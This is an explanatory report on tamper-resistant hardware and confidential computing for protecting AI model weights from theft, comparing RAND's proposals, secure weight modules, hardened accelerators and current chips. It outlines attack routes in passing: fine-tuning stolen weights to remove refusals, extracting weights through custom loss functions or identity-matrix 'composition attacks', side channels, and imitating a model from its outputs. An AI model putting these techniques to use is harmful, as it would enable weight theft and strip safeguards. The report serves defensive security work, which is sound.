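# Hardware security modules for AI model weights: proposed devices and the research they need

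## What a hardware security module does, and why model weights are harder to protect than keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs, and certification authorities use them to sign the certificates that let web browsers recognise genuine sites. Several groups of security researchers have proposed a similar device for AI, the secure weight module. It would hold a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in a sealed enclosure and run the model there, giving nobody a way to copy the weights.

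Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of these numbers until the model predicts text well. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose study of weight theft supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the weights, the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together) and computing power for inference (running the trained model). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND estimated that inference would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

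A developer who offers a model over the internet sees every request, and can refuse some of them or close an abuser's account. These controls don't apply to someone running stolen weights on their own hardware. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that use and misuse are harder to monitor when a model runs locally than when people reach it through the developer's interface. A thief can also remove the model's own refusals, because they are learned in training and reside largely in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which further training (fine-tuning) on relatively few examples removed such safeguards and left the model's capabilities intact. A prompt that gets around the safeguards works only within one conversation, whereas fine-tuning stolen weights produces a permanently unrestricted version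 that the thief can pass on to others and no one can recall.

### Signing a document

The US standards institute NIST defines a hardware security module (HSM) as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and does cryptographic processing (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Security*, 2022).

Suppose a company wants to sign a contract digitally. Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically linked keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The company's HSM generated the private key from its own source of random numbers, and no readable copy has ever existed outside the casing. To sign the contract, an ordinary server first reduces it to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the text changes. The server sends the hash to the HSM and specifies which key to use. The HSM checks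 that the server has permission, computes the signature without releasing the private key, and sends the signature back. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the company signed exactly this contract.

An intruder who takes over the server can still submit hashes and collect signatures until somebody notices and cuts off access, but can't copy the key and keep signing afterward. An HSM is thus much better at preventing theft of a secret than misuse of it, and a device of the same design for weights would have the same limit.

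An HSM protects keys through four properties. First, the keys are non-extractable, meaning that no command returns them in readable form, though many HSMs allow encrypted backups. Second, the device accepts only a short list of commands, such as generate, sign, decrypt and delete, which leaves an attacker little to probe. Third, if sensors detect someone drilling or prying at the casing, the device immediately erases its keys, a step known as zeroization. Products differ a good deal in this tamper response, and the US standard FIPS 140-3 grades them on four levels. Fourth, through attestation, the device gives a signed proof of its identity and of the code it is running, so a remote customer can tell it from an imitation.

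Attestation starts from the root of trust, a small hardware component that holds the device's identity key and checks the first code the device runs. That code checks the next piece of software, which checks the one after it. Bartock and colleagues point out that if the root is unchangeable hardware, attackers cannot rewrite it, but the manufacturer cannot repair a mistake in it either. They therefore advise designers to keep the root as small as possible.

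### Why encrypting the weights is not enough

Encryption already protects data at rest on a disk and in transit over a cable, so anyone who steals the disk or taps the cable gets gibberish. But to run a model, a processor normally has to work on the decrypted weights, because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far slower. Bartock and colleagues write that most encryption products protect data at rest but leave it decrypted and vulnerable during use.

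A large model runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator is controlled by a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor and operating system, which loads the model, passes in requests and collects results. While the model runs, its weights are held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the accelerator. The accelerator reads weights from HBM again for every token it produces.

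A company can add an ordinary HSM to this arrangement today. The HSM stores the key to an encrypted weight file. When a server starts up, it authenticates itself, the HSM unlocks the file, and the host copies the decrypted weights into HBM. The HSM has worked as designed, but the weights are now readable on a machine outside it. An administrator with deep access to the host, or malware with the same privileges, can then copy them. A secure weight module would run the model inside its own boundary. Encrypted weights would go in once and be decrypted there, and afterwards only prompts would enter and only answers would leave. The idea is plausible because, as RAND observes, most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the whole set. A customer who wants an essay summarised needs only the model's output, just as the company with the contract needed only a signature.

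Between these two arrangements lies confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the operating system and the machine's operator should not be able to read. Attestation decides what goes into a TEE, in a sequence that Bartock and colleagues set out:

1. The TEE computes a hash of its own code and fixed data, and adds a public key whose private half it has just generated inside.
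2. It signs this bundle and sends it to the owner of the secret.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the hash with the value expected for the approved code.
4. If both are right, the owner encrypts the secret with the TEE's public key and sends it over. Nothing else on the server can read it.

With a model, the secret in step 4 could be the key to the weight file.

The security of such an arrangement depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Gekker and colleagues write that even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

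Secrets can also leak when every component works as designed. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or radio emission, that reveals what a device is processing. In the cache-timing attacks that Bartock and colleagues describe, a program that isn't allowed to read another program's memory measures how long certain memory accesses take. It uses the delays to infer which parts of the processor's shared cache the other program has used, and sometimes what values it was handling.

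### Four differences between keys and weights

Model weights are harder to enclose and erase than keys because they are much larger. A typical modern encryption key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. In 2024, RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. A key fits in a tiny memory deep inside a chip, surrounded by protective layers, and the chip can wipe it instantly. A terabyte of weights fills the high-bandwidth memory of several accelerators, and data has to travel between them, so the device must either enclose all that memory and wiring within its sealed boundary or encrypt whatever passes outside it. A device can make a stored, encrypted copy of the weights useless by destroying its key, but this doesn't erase weights already decrypted in memory when an intruder arrives.

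The large size of model weights also helps the defender, an advantage HSMs lack because keys are so small. At one megabit per second, leaking a terabyte of weights takes 93 days, while leaking a 32-byte key takes about a quarter of a millisecond. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force of AI and security specialists, therefore proposes a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the part of the network that holds the weights, so that a barrier remains if the other defences fail.

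**Computation per request.** An RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key, a common size, takes about a million multiplications. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about two quadrillion operations for a thousand-token answer, some two billion times as many. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which lowers the ratio, but it remains very large. Because signing takes so little computation, the maker of an HSM can use a slow, modest chip and encase it in protective material. Gekker and colleagues contrast the relatively simple cryptographic chips in existing HSMs with the hardware a secure weight module would have to enclose, in effect a full GPU.

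Model weights are harder to protect than keys partly because they change. A signing key stays the same from when the HSM generates it until its owner retires it. Weights change at every step of training, over runs that can last months, and developers save intermediate copies. Fine-tuning can change the weights again after the model is finished. Thiergart and colleagues list four kinds of work that need direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (research into how a model's internal workings produce its answers). Only inference closely resembles the use of a key in an HSM, because the secret is fixed and the requests are standard. A device that only ran inference could protect a deployed model, but the same model would remain exposed in the developer's laboratory during the other three kinds of work.

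**What the output reveals.** Cryptographers design signature schemes so that an attacker who collects a vast number of signatures still cannot recover the key or forge a new signature. For good schemes they can prove this, given stated assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Gekker and colleagues say that decades of cryptographic research made the operations of HSMs provably safe and that inference has no equivalent body of work. Part of the obstacle is that a model's answer is useful because it passes on something the weights encode, whereas a signature is useful without revealing anything about the key. An attacker who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model, a form of model extraction, without touching the hardware.

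The first two differences are mainly matters of engineering and cost. The fourth is harder, because a perfect enclosure would do nothing about it.

### The attackers in question

How strong the device must be depends on who might try to steal the weights. RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to attacks on the research ideas behind a model. To distinguish security for weights from security for ideas, it renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights, but other sources still use the older "SL5".

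| Class and level | An operation comparable to | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders at the company | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, SL4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million |
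| OC5, SL5 | 1,000 specialists with state resources, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The step from OC4 to OC5 is larger than the headcount suggests. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND defines an OC5 operation as comparable to the work of 1,000 people with backgrounds in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on a single target, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use state infrastructure, access their government has built over decades, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

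SL5 is the level meant for that attacker, and RAND words it more cautiously than the others. It says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their opponents, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most cyber-capable institutions. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

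RAND also catalogued 38 ways to get at weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in, and warned that strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible". Under its benchmark for that level, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. Production use is the hard part because a model with customers has to answer requests from outside. For that case, RAND called for more research and recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface specialised for machine learning.

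## The devices that have been proposed

AI safety researchers and engineers have informally discussed the idea of an HSM for AI models online. One suggestion is that a developer could install a closed model on a customer's premises without handing over a usable copy, if the device resisted physical attack well enough. Some participants have sketched safer accelerators in more detail. In one sketch, dedicated circuits hold the encryption keys so that no software on the chip can access them, and the chip running the model can send its answers only to a supervising model that checks them. The sketch includes the caveat that code able to read the weights could still leak them, for instance by varying the timing of its messages.

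OpenAI made a narrower proposal in its 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It called for trusted computing on accelerators, which in practice means extending confidential computing from the host's processor to the GPU. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, and a developer could encrypt weights so that only a chosen GPU or group of GPUs could decrypt them. The weights would stay encrypted as they passed through storage, the network and the host. The device would still be a general-purpose GPU, with no sealed enclosure around it.

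### RAND's two steps

RAND, whose study came out in the same year, asked for something like OpenAI's scheme at SL4 and for an HSM-like device at SL5.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights. The weights stay in a protected setup, which may be a single machine or a whole data centre. Every connection to the outside world passes through a simple, specialised chip that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only requests for inference and, if necessary, training. Inside the setup, confidential computing protects the weights, on three conditions:

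- The TEE must resist physical attack, which the GPU versions available in 2024 did not.
- The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and must never release it.
- The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have approved in advance. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the answer and nothing else.

For SL5, RAND lets developers store weights in one of two ways. The first is on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by any route, including USB sticks and paper. The second is in what RAND calls an HSM variant for machine learning, which holds the weights themselves inside its TEE, not just their key. This device can perform only inference and fine-tuning. Its hardware enforces these limits, so an attacker who got malicious code signed still could not add a command that exports weights.

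Fine-tuning makes the interface harder to restrict because it needs a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are, and researchers like to write their own. RAND warns that an engineer who can run a model with any loss function and see the resulting score can easily extract the weights. The engineer only has to write a function that sets the score to the value of the first weight, then the second, and so on. The device would therefore have to accept only a limited set of loss functions, and RAND leaves open how much freedom to allow.

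A tamperproof enclosure surrounds the whole device. RAND recommends one that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", apparently a mistake, since the standard's highest level is 4. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance.

RAND expected developers to use such devices wherever a trained model ran, whether for the public, the developer's own staff or a customer running it on site. A company that could not train the model inside the device would train it on the isolated network and load the weights onto the device there. The loaded device would be the only storage allowed to leave that network. A popular model would need many devices, and they would have to exchange data efficiently. RAND knew of no existing implementation. Its open questions included whether one device should be able to copy weights to another, and how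 to stop an attacker from reconstructing weights from inference results or gradients (the correction signals that training produces).

The argument for the device rests on the precedent of root certificate authorities, which hold private keys on which much of the internet's security depends. RAND reasons from their example that sealed hardware with a few fixed commands is far more robust than the other measures in its study, because no employee or group of employees can get at the secret and an administrator has less to misconfigure. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because a model's weights are needed for every request, while a root authority normally keeps its key offline and signs with it only occasionally, leaving routine signing to subordinate keys that it can replace.

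RAND did not estimate how long the device would take to develop, saying only that some of the work for SL5 may require years. It also wrote that it had avoided measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, which is hard to reconcile with its own list of open questions. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Sella Nevo, who led the study, called on the White House to coordinate a national effort by defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies over the following two to three years. It was published by IFP, an American think tank.

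### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker et al., July 2026) gives the fullest description of a secure weight module. All computation on the weights takes place inside the module, and the hardware limits outside access to a minimal set of commands for inference "and potentially other functions".

On an ordinary AI server, a request passes through several layers of software before it reaches the weights. A hypervisor divides the machine among its users, an operating system manages each share, and drivers pass instructions to the GPU. The GPU then executes whatever program it receives, even one that copies memory instead of running a model. An attacker who controls any of these layers may be able to reach the weights. The module that Gekker and colleagues describe has no hypervisor, operating system kernel, drivers or general-purpose instruction set, and its circuits can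 carry out only the permitted commands.

Gekker and colleagues expect two benefits from a dedicated inference chip. An attacker would have far fewer components to probe, and engineers may be able to verify the design formally, by proving mathematically that no sequence of inputs makes it release weights. Such a proof is probably impractical for a commodity processor, which has billions of transistors and complicated internal workings. They call the dedicated chip a "potentially more tractable target", though nobody has yet designed one. They also see uses beyond the AI companies, in national security settings where TEEs are not strong enough and in international agreements, where keeping the weights in hardware could let one country check another's commitments about a model.

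Gekker and colleagues divide the work into five projects:

1. An inference interface that limits how much the answers reveal about the model. The device might return only the likeliest words, add calibrated noise, or watch for patterns of requests that suggest an attempt at extraction. The model's architecture may have to change to suit the interface.
2. An accelerator that can do only inference, with the weights in a memory that the chip's owner can write once and never read out.
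3. A specification for tamper resistance against OC5 attackers. FIPS 140-3 is a starting point, but its drafters did not have nation-states explicitly in mind.
4. The complete module, which combines the first three.
5. Procedures for attestation, key management and updates. These include deciding who generates and holds the keys, a matter of policy as much as engineering.

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they put the complete module "likely several years" from production. The interface may take longest to settle, because nobody knows whether a solution exists for the more demanding uses of a model. Gekker and colleagues treat extraction through a model's answers as an open problem that must be solved before the full device is possible, whereas RAND had left it to separate safeguards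 two years earlier.

The module also has to be fast enough for companies to want it. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss, but the figure is not based on a prototype or measurement. They expect the accelerator's design to reduce speed more than the security features do. Operators would also need another way to diagnose faults, since engineers normally find them by looking inside the machine. The module might send out signed error reports, or a limited stream of operating data that reveals nothing about the weights.

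### A GPU in a box, or a new chip?

The description of the second project contains a contradiction that affects the whole proposal. Gekker and colleagues first write that the module requires "effectively a full GPU" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. A few lines later they call for a dedicated inference chip with a limited set of instructions and no general-purpose commands. They then describe the complete device as a "tamper-resistant GPU module" with an inference accelerator inside. They may be using "GPU" loosely, for any chip with the size and power of one, but taken literally, a full GPU and a dedicated inference chip are different products.

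A manufacturer could build the first by designing an enclosure, cooling and a restricted interface for an existing GPU. Developers could keep most of their software, and the device might arrive sooner. But an attacker who got past the interface would reach an ordinary GPU. It would still run arbitrary programs and depend on its drivers and internal software, so the small attack surface and the prospect of a formal proof would largely disappear.

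The purpose-built chip keeps both benefits but costs much more. Somebody has to design it, manufacture it and persuade developers to adapt their models to it, and a chip limited to a fixed set of operations may not suit the models of a few years later. The 10% target is also harder to define for a new chip. Engineers can compare a sealed GPU's speed with that of the same GPU outside the box, but a new chip has no obvious baseline. If the baseline is the best GPU on sale, the secure chip's designers have to come within 10% of Nvidia's speed.

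### How experts ranked the module

Gekker and colleagues rank the secure weight module as the eighth highest priority in AI security. The ranking came from a workshop of 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, whom the organisers invited largely through professional networks. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The module averaged 35.54, which implies that roughly a third of those who rated it gave it the top rating. It came ninth of the 68 projects by raw score, and moved up to eighth when the organisers merged two higher-ranked items about sharing information.

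The module did not make the list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. That list ranks priorities by importance divided by the effort required, as estimated by seven further experts, and divided again by the number of existing efforts plus one. The module scored 0.03. The top-ranked priority, an online collection of security guidance, scored 2.29, although its importance rating was only a quarter of the module's. Any formula of this kind favours projects that require little effort and that nobody has started. Confidential computing came fourth in importance but scored only 0.02.

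The item that participants rated, a "high-end, tamper-proof secure enclave for storing and using AI model weights", was also vaguer than the device described above. Individual experts wrote the detailed sections of *AI Security Priorities* separately, drawing on their own knowledge. The ranking is therefore evidence that a small group of specialists wants strong hardware protection for weights, but it does not show whether they would prefer a chip without an operating system to a better-protected GPU.

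Four authors disclosed commercial interests. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers. Lahav and Nevo founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists recommendations that could benefit these companies, including security testing, audits and agent oversight, but it does not list the weight module. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' businesses.

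Sella Nevo and Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 study and *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Gekker and Omer Nevo are also among the acknowledged contributors to the draft SL5 standard. Because these documents come from a fairly small circle of specialists, their agreement on the need for new hardware is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected authors would be.

### The hardened accelerator

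The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues instead starts from the accelerators that AI companies already buy and lists the protections that manufacturers should add. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project inside a non-profit that brings together AI developers, chip providers, data centre operators and security officials. The task force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that its mission is to enable American AI labs to switch to SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so.

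A lab can switch that quickly only if the hardware is already in place. The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and a manufacturer must design security features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI companies to write the features into purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed. On delivery, the AI company would test a sample to confirm, for example, that the chips reject unsigned code.

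The first requirement is a root of trust in every accelerator. The manufacturer embeds an identity key in the chip, for instance by permanently setting tiny fuses, and adds secure storage for other keys, which the host cannot read. The accelerator refuses any firmware (built-in control software) that lacks the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host. The owner of the weights uses attestation to check an accelerator before sending them, and accelerators use it to check one another before exchanging data, all without trusting the host.

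A host can normally read and write an accelerator's memory directly, which makes it easy to load data but also to steal it. Thiergart and colleagues require memory isolation, in which the accelerator controls this access and the host cannot override it. Encrypted weights arrive through the host, and the accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It must also finish encrypting any outgoing data before it restores the host's access. On current Nvidia Blackwell chips, by contrast, the isolation depends on a TEE in the host's processor.

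Accelerators that share a large model constantly pass each other intermediate results and, during training, weight updates. The draft requires encryption on all of these links, so that someone who taps a cable or circuit board learns nothing. This is separate from the encryption that protects data passing through the host, and Thiergart and colleagues insist on both.

The accelerator must also resist physical attack, and the draft extends this protection further than many security chips do. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in readable form, including the accelerator's memory if the weights are unencrypted there. Shielding only the component that holds the keys would not be enough, because an intruder who can read the decrypted weights in the computing cores doesn't need the keys. The draft leaves the methods to each organisation's risk assessment.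 It lists zeroization as an option but doesn't specify how quickly the chip must detect an intrusion or how much it must erase.

The last and least familiar requirement is execution integrity. Every program that runs on the accelerator must carry an approved signature, including the small routines, called kernels, that perform single operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker can combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, a compromised host could make the accelerator multiply a table of weights by an identity matrix. This produces an exact copy of the weights, labelled as an ordinary intermediate result. A second approved operation, which sends results out of the chip, can then send out this copy. Neither operation is suspicious, because the model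 needs both to work.

The draft suggests two defences. Firmware can check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that also removes the host's processor from the trusted computing base. Alternatively, developers can fuse many operations into one large kernel and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or in combination with other kernels. This does not require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either defence will work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, where the sequence of operations changes often. They also leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

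The draft surrounds the accelerator with other defenses, so it does not have to stop every attack by itself. The accelerator sits in a Weight Enclave, an air-gapped subnetwork behind a physical cap on outgoing data (the egress limit). Shielded racks weaken its radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. A secure weight module on a customer's premises might have none of these protections.

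### The designs compared

The table sets these designs side by side, together with the confidential computing that RAND asked for at SL4.

| Design | Where the boundary lies | What must be trusted | Operations allowed | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing at SL4 (2024) | Around a TEE, inside a protected setup | The TEE's hardware and firmware, and the audited code | Inference | Commercial GPU versions, without the required physical protection |
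| HSM variant for SL5 (2024) | Around a sealed device that holds the weights | The device's hardware, enclosure and restricted interface | Inference and limited fine-tuning | No known implementation in 2024 |
| Secure weight module (2026) | Around a sealed device that holds the weights and does all the computing | Fixed circuits, the enclosure and whoever manages the keys | Inference, possibly a few others | A proposal, probably several years from production |
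| Hardened accelerator (2026) | Around each accelerator, with encrypted links between them | The chip, its firmware and every approved program | Any approved work, including training and research | Some features in commercial chips, with gaps |

The sealed devices and the hardened accelerator also suit different customers. RAND wanted its device mainly for models in production, which have to answer requests from outside. The network in the draft standard has no outside connections, so a company could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues instead have in mind a lab whose models do most of their valuable work internally, by automating AI research. Such a lab needs to train and modify its models every day, which a chip limited to inference could not do.

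The more flexible a device is, the more its owner has to trust. With a fixed-function module, engineers examine a single design that doesn't change after it leaves the factory. The owner of a hardened accelerator has to assess every new program, both alone and in combination with those already approved, for as long as researchers keep writing them. An error at any point could let an attacker extract the weights, although the egress limit would slow the theft.

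Both routes still require trusting the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during production can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection, and they ask chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards. Gekker and colleagues point out that hardware vendors also manage the keys by default in today's TEE systems, and they suggest that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement.

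## What current AI chips protect, and what they leave exposed

A GPU with confidential computing is the closest thing to a secure weight module that a company can buy today. According to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, the first was Nvidia's H100, which shipped with the feature in July 2023. Unlike an ordinary GPU, the H100 keeps weights away from an attacker who has taken over the host. But it has no tamper-resistant enclosure, and part of its protection depends on the host's processor, usually made by Intel or AMD.

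*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how a developer could use such chips to protect a model. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. Its staff also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, so this design comes from the same small group behind the proposals for new hardware.

### The weights' path through a confidential server

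Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume three parties: the developer who owns the model, the customer who sends prompts, and the service provider who owns the machines. Each treats the other two as possible thieves. Suppose a developer wants to run a model in a cloud company's data centre without giving the cloud company a chance to copy it. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the software for doing this on its own GPUs. Taken together, the two designs move the weights as follows:

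1. The developer encrypts the weights and the architecture and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. Anyone who copies the file at this stage gets nothing readable, though a patient thief could keep it in case the key leaks later.
2. The cloud company's host starts a confidential virtual machine. This is a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from everything else on the host, including the operating system. It contains a program that will load and run the model. The hardware records hashes of this code as the virtual machine starts, and debugging tools stay off.
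3. The virtual machine collects signed evidence about its state from the processor and the GPU, and sends it to a key server elsewhere.
4. A verification service compares the evidence with a list of approved values. It can pass the GPU's part to an attestation service that Nvidia runs. If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weight file, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.
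5. The program decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine. It then encrypts them again, this time for the GPU, and sends them over the bus, the connection between processor and GPU.
6. The GPU decrypts the weights and stores them in a region of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the host cannot read.
7. Prompts reach the GPU by the same route. The GPU encrypts each answer before returning it to the virtual machine, which sends it on to the customer.

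On this route, the weights are readable first in the virtual machine and then in the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter version in which only the GPU can obtain the key, so the host's processor forwards data it cannot read and needs no TEE. Nvidia's architecture uses the version with two TEEs, so a thief can attack either one.

Confidential virtual machines mainly protect the weights from the people who run the servers. An ordinary HSM leaves decrypted weights on the host, where an administrator can copy them, but dumping a confidential virtual machine's memory yields only ciphertext. Nvidia says that searching the disks or attaching administrative debugging tools will not expose the weights either. The cloud company can still shut the model down, because the design doesn't protect availability.

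It offers much less protection against mistakes in the developer's own program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the software that may run alongside the decrypted weights, including the Linux kernel and large machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. If the code that reads incoming prompts has a bug that lets a customer run commands inside the virtual machine, the customer is inside the same boundary as the weights. Attestation does not reveal the bug, because the hash still matches the approved program, which contains it.

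Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the program to be small, and general enough that developers can load new models without changing it. They also want all three parties to be able to read its source code. They recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results match, because whoever compiles the program could otherwise add code that isn't in the source.

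### What the protection costs in speed

Neither the Pattern Labs and Anthropic document nor Nvidia's gives a measured slowdown for any model, chip or workload. Most of the slowdown would probably come when the model loads, because encryption adds work whenever data crosses the bus, and the weights cross it only then. Suppose the bus carries 50 gigabytes a second and encryption halves that rate. Loading a terabyte of weights would take 40 seconds instead of 20, and the server might then run for weeks. A thousand-word prompt is a few kilobytes, so encrypting it takes almost no time.

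By this reasoning, a large model that spends most of its time computing inside the GPU should lose little speed. A job that keeps moving data between host and GPU, such as one that stores part of a long conversation in the host's memory, should lose more. Spreading a model over many GPUs adds further overhead, because the chips exchange intermediate results for every token and those links need encryption too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links out of their design and treat the accelerator as a single device.

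### Which chips offer it

Nvidia has extended confidential computing with each generation of chips. According to elsiejang1, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not support it for large-scale training. Blackwell, announced in March 2024, begins to remove that limit by encrypting the traffic between GPUs that work together on a large model.

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal for customers who rent whole servers. These customers run their own operating system directly on the hardware, with no hypervisor dividing the machine among several customers. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets developers of frontier models run sensitive work on other companies' dedicated servers while managing the software themselves. Nvidia already had options for virtual machines and for containers, which are commonly used to package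 and deploy software.

Nvidia also extended confidential computing to more of its systems, including the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and two eight-GPU systems from the newer Rubin generation, the HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8. Google Cloud is adding support on its GB300 NVL72 machines. Jiemian News names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the other cloud companies that support the technology. For the bare-metal option, it lists hardware isolation, attestation and access control as protections but does not mention a tamper-resistant enclosure.

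Other accelerators offered less in early 2026, when elsiejang1 compared them using public documentation:

- **AMD's Instinct GPUs** had no TEE of their own. AMD's processors can extend a confidential virtual machine to a GPU through an encrypted, authenticated connection, but security then depends on the processor's TEE.
- **Google's TPUs** had a root of trust and checked their own software at start-up, but did not encrypt their memory. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that they did not yet support confidential computing on the chip.
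- **Amazon's Trainium chips** relied on Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating customers from one another and from its own staff. Nitro can check that a server runs approved software before the weights are decrypted. The chips had no memory encryption of their own.

These differences matter because a developer often runs the same model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and a thief needs to copy the weights from only one of them. A developer could keep its most sensitive models on the best-protected chips, but it would give up part of its computing capacity.

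Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design for running confidential inference on accelerators that lack a TEE. A small trusted program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that can read the decrypted weights. The rest of the inference server uses the loader like an accelerator, sending it encrypted data and getting encrypted results back. Engineers can change the rest of the server without changing the loader. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has then signed, but an attacker might still copy the weights by combining approved operations.

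Anthropic acknowledges that this arrangement relies for now on its computing providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator is not yet well-established technology. It presented the design as early research. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attaching an unprotected accelerator to a processor's TEE is "not airtight", partly because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted.

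Companies also sell "confidential inference" to protect the customer's data rather than the weights. Cohere, a Canadian developer, offers a service called Model Vault that encrypts prompts and answers so that Cohere itself cannot read them (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it does not leak data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a system can protect the customer's data, the model or both, and that each goal needs its own design. Assuring customers that nobody can read their prompts therefore does not show that the weights are safe from theft.

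### Readable weights in GPU memory

In step 6 the weights arrive in the GPU's memory, where the H100 stores them unencrypted. According to elsiejang1, the H100 protects this memory by access control, using circuits in the GPU that block requests from the host. Nvidia's architecture document describes workloads on Hopper and Blackwell as "memory-encrypted" but doesn't specify whether this covers the GPU's HBM or only the host's memory.

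Access control works as long as every request goes through the circuits that enforce it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list ways a flaw could get around them: a bug in the GPU's firmware might let the host read a protected region, or an attacker might load a second program onto the GPU and read the memory from inside. Somebody who could connect directly to the memory would bypass the access control. Encrypting the memory would help against a direct connection, but less against a malicious program on the GPU, because the hardware decrypts data for any program it treats as authorised.

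Connecting to HBM is much harder than connecting to a server's ordinary memory, which comes on removable modules that plug into sockets. HBM sits in the same package as the GPU, joined to it by thousands of microscopic wires. None of the physical attacks described below reached it. The readable weights in HBM are a known gap in the design, but that gap is still a long way from a demonstrated theft.

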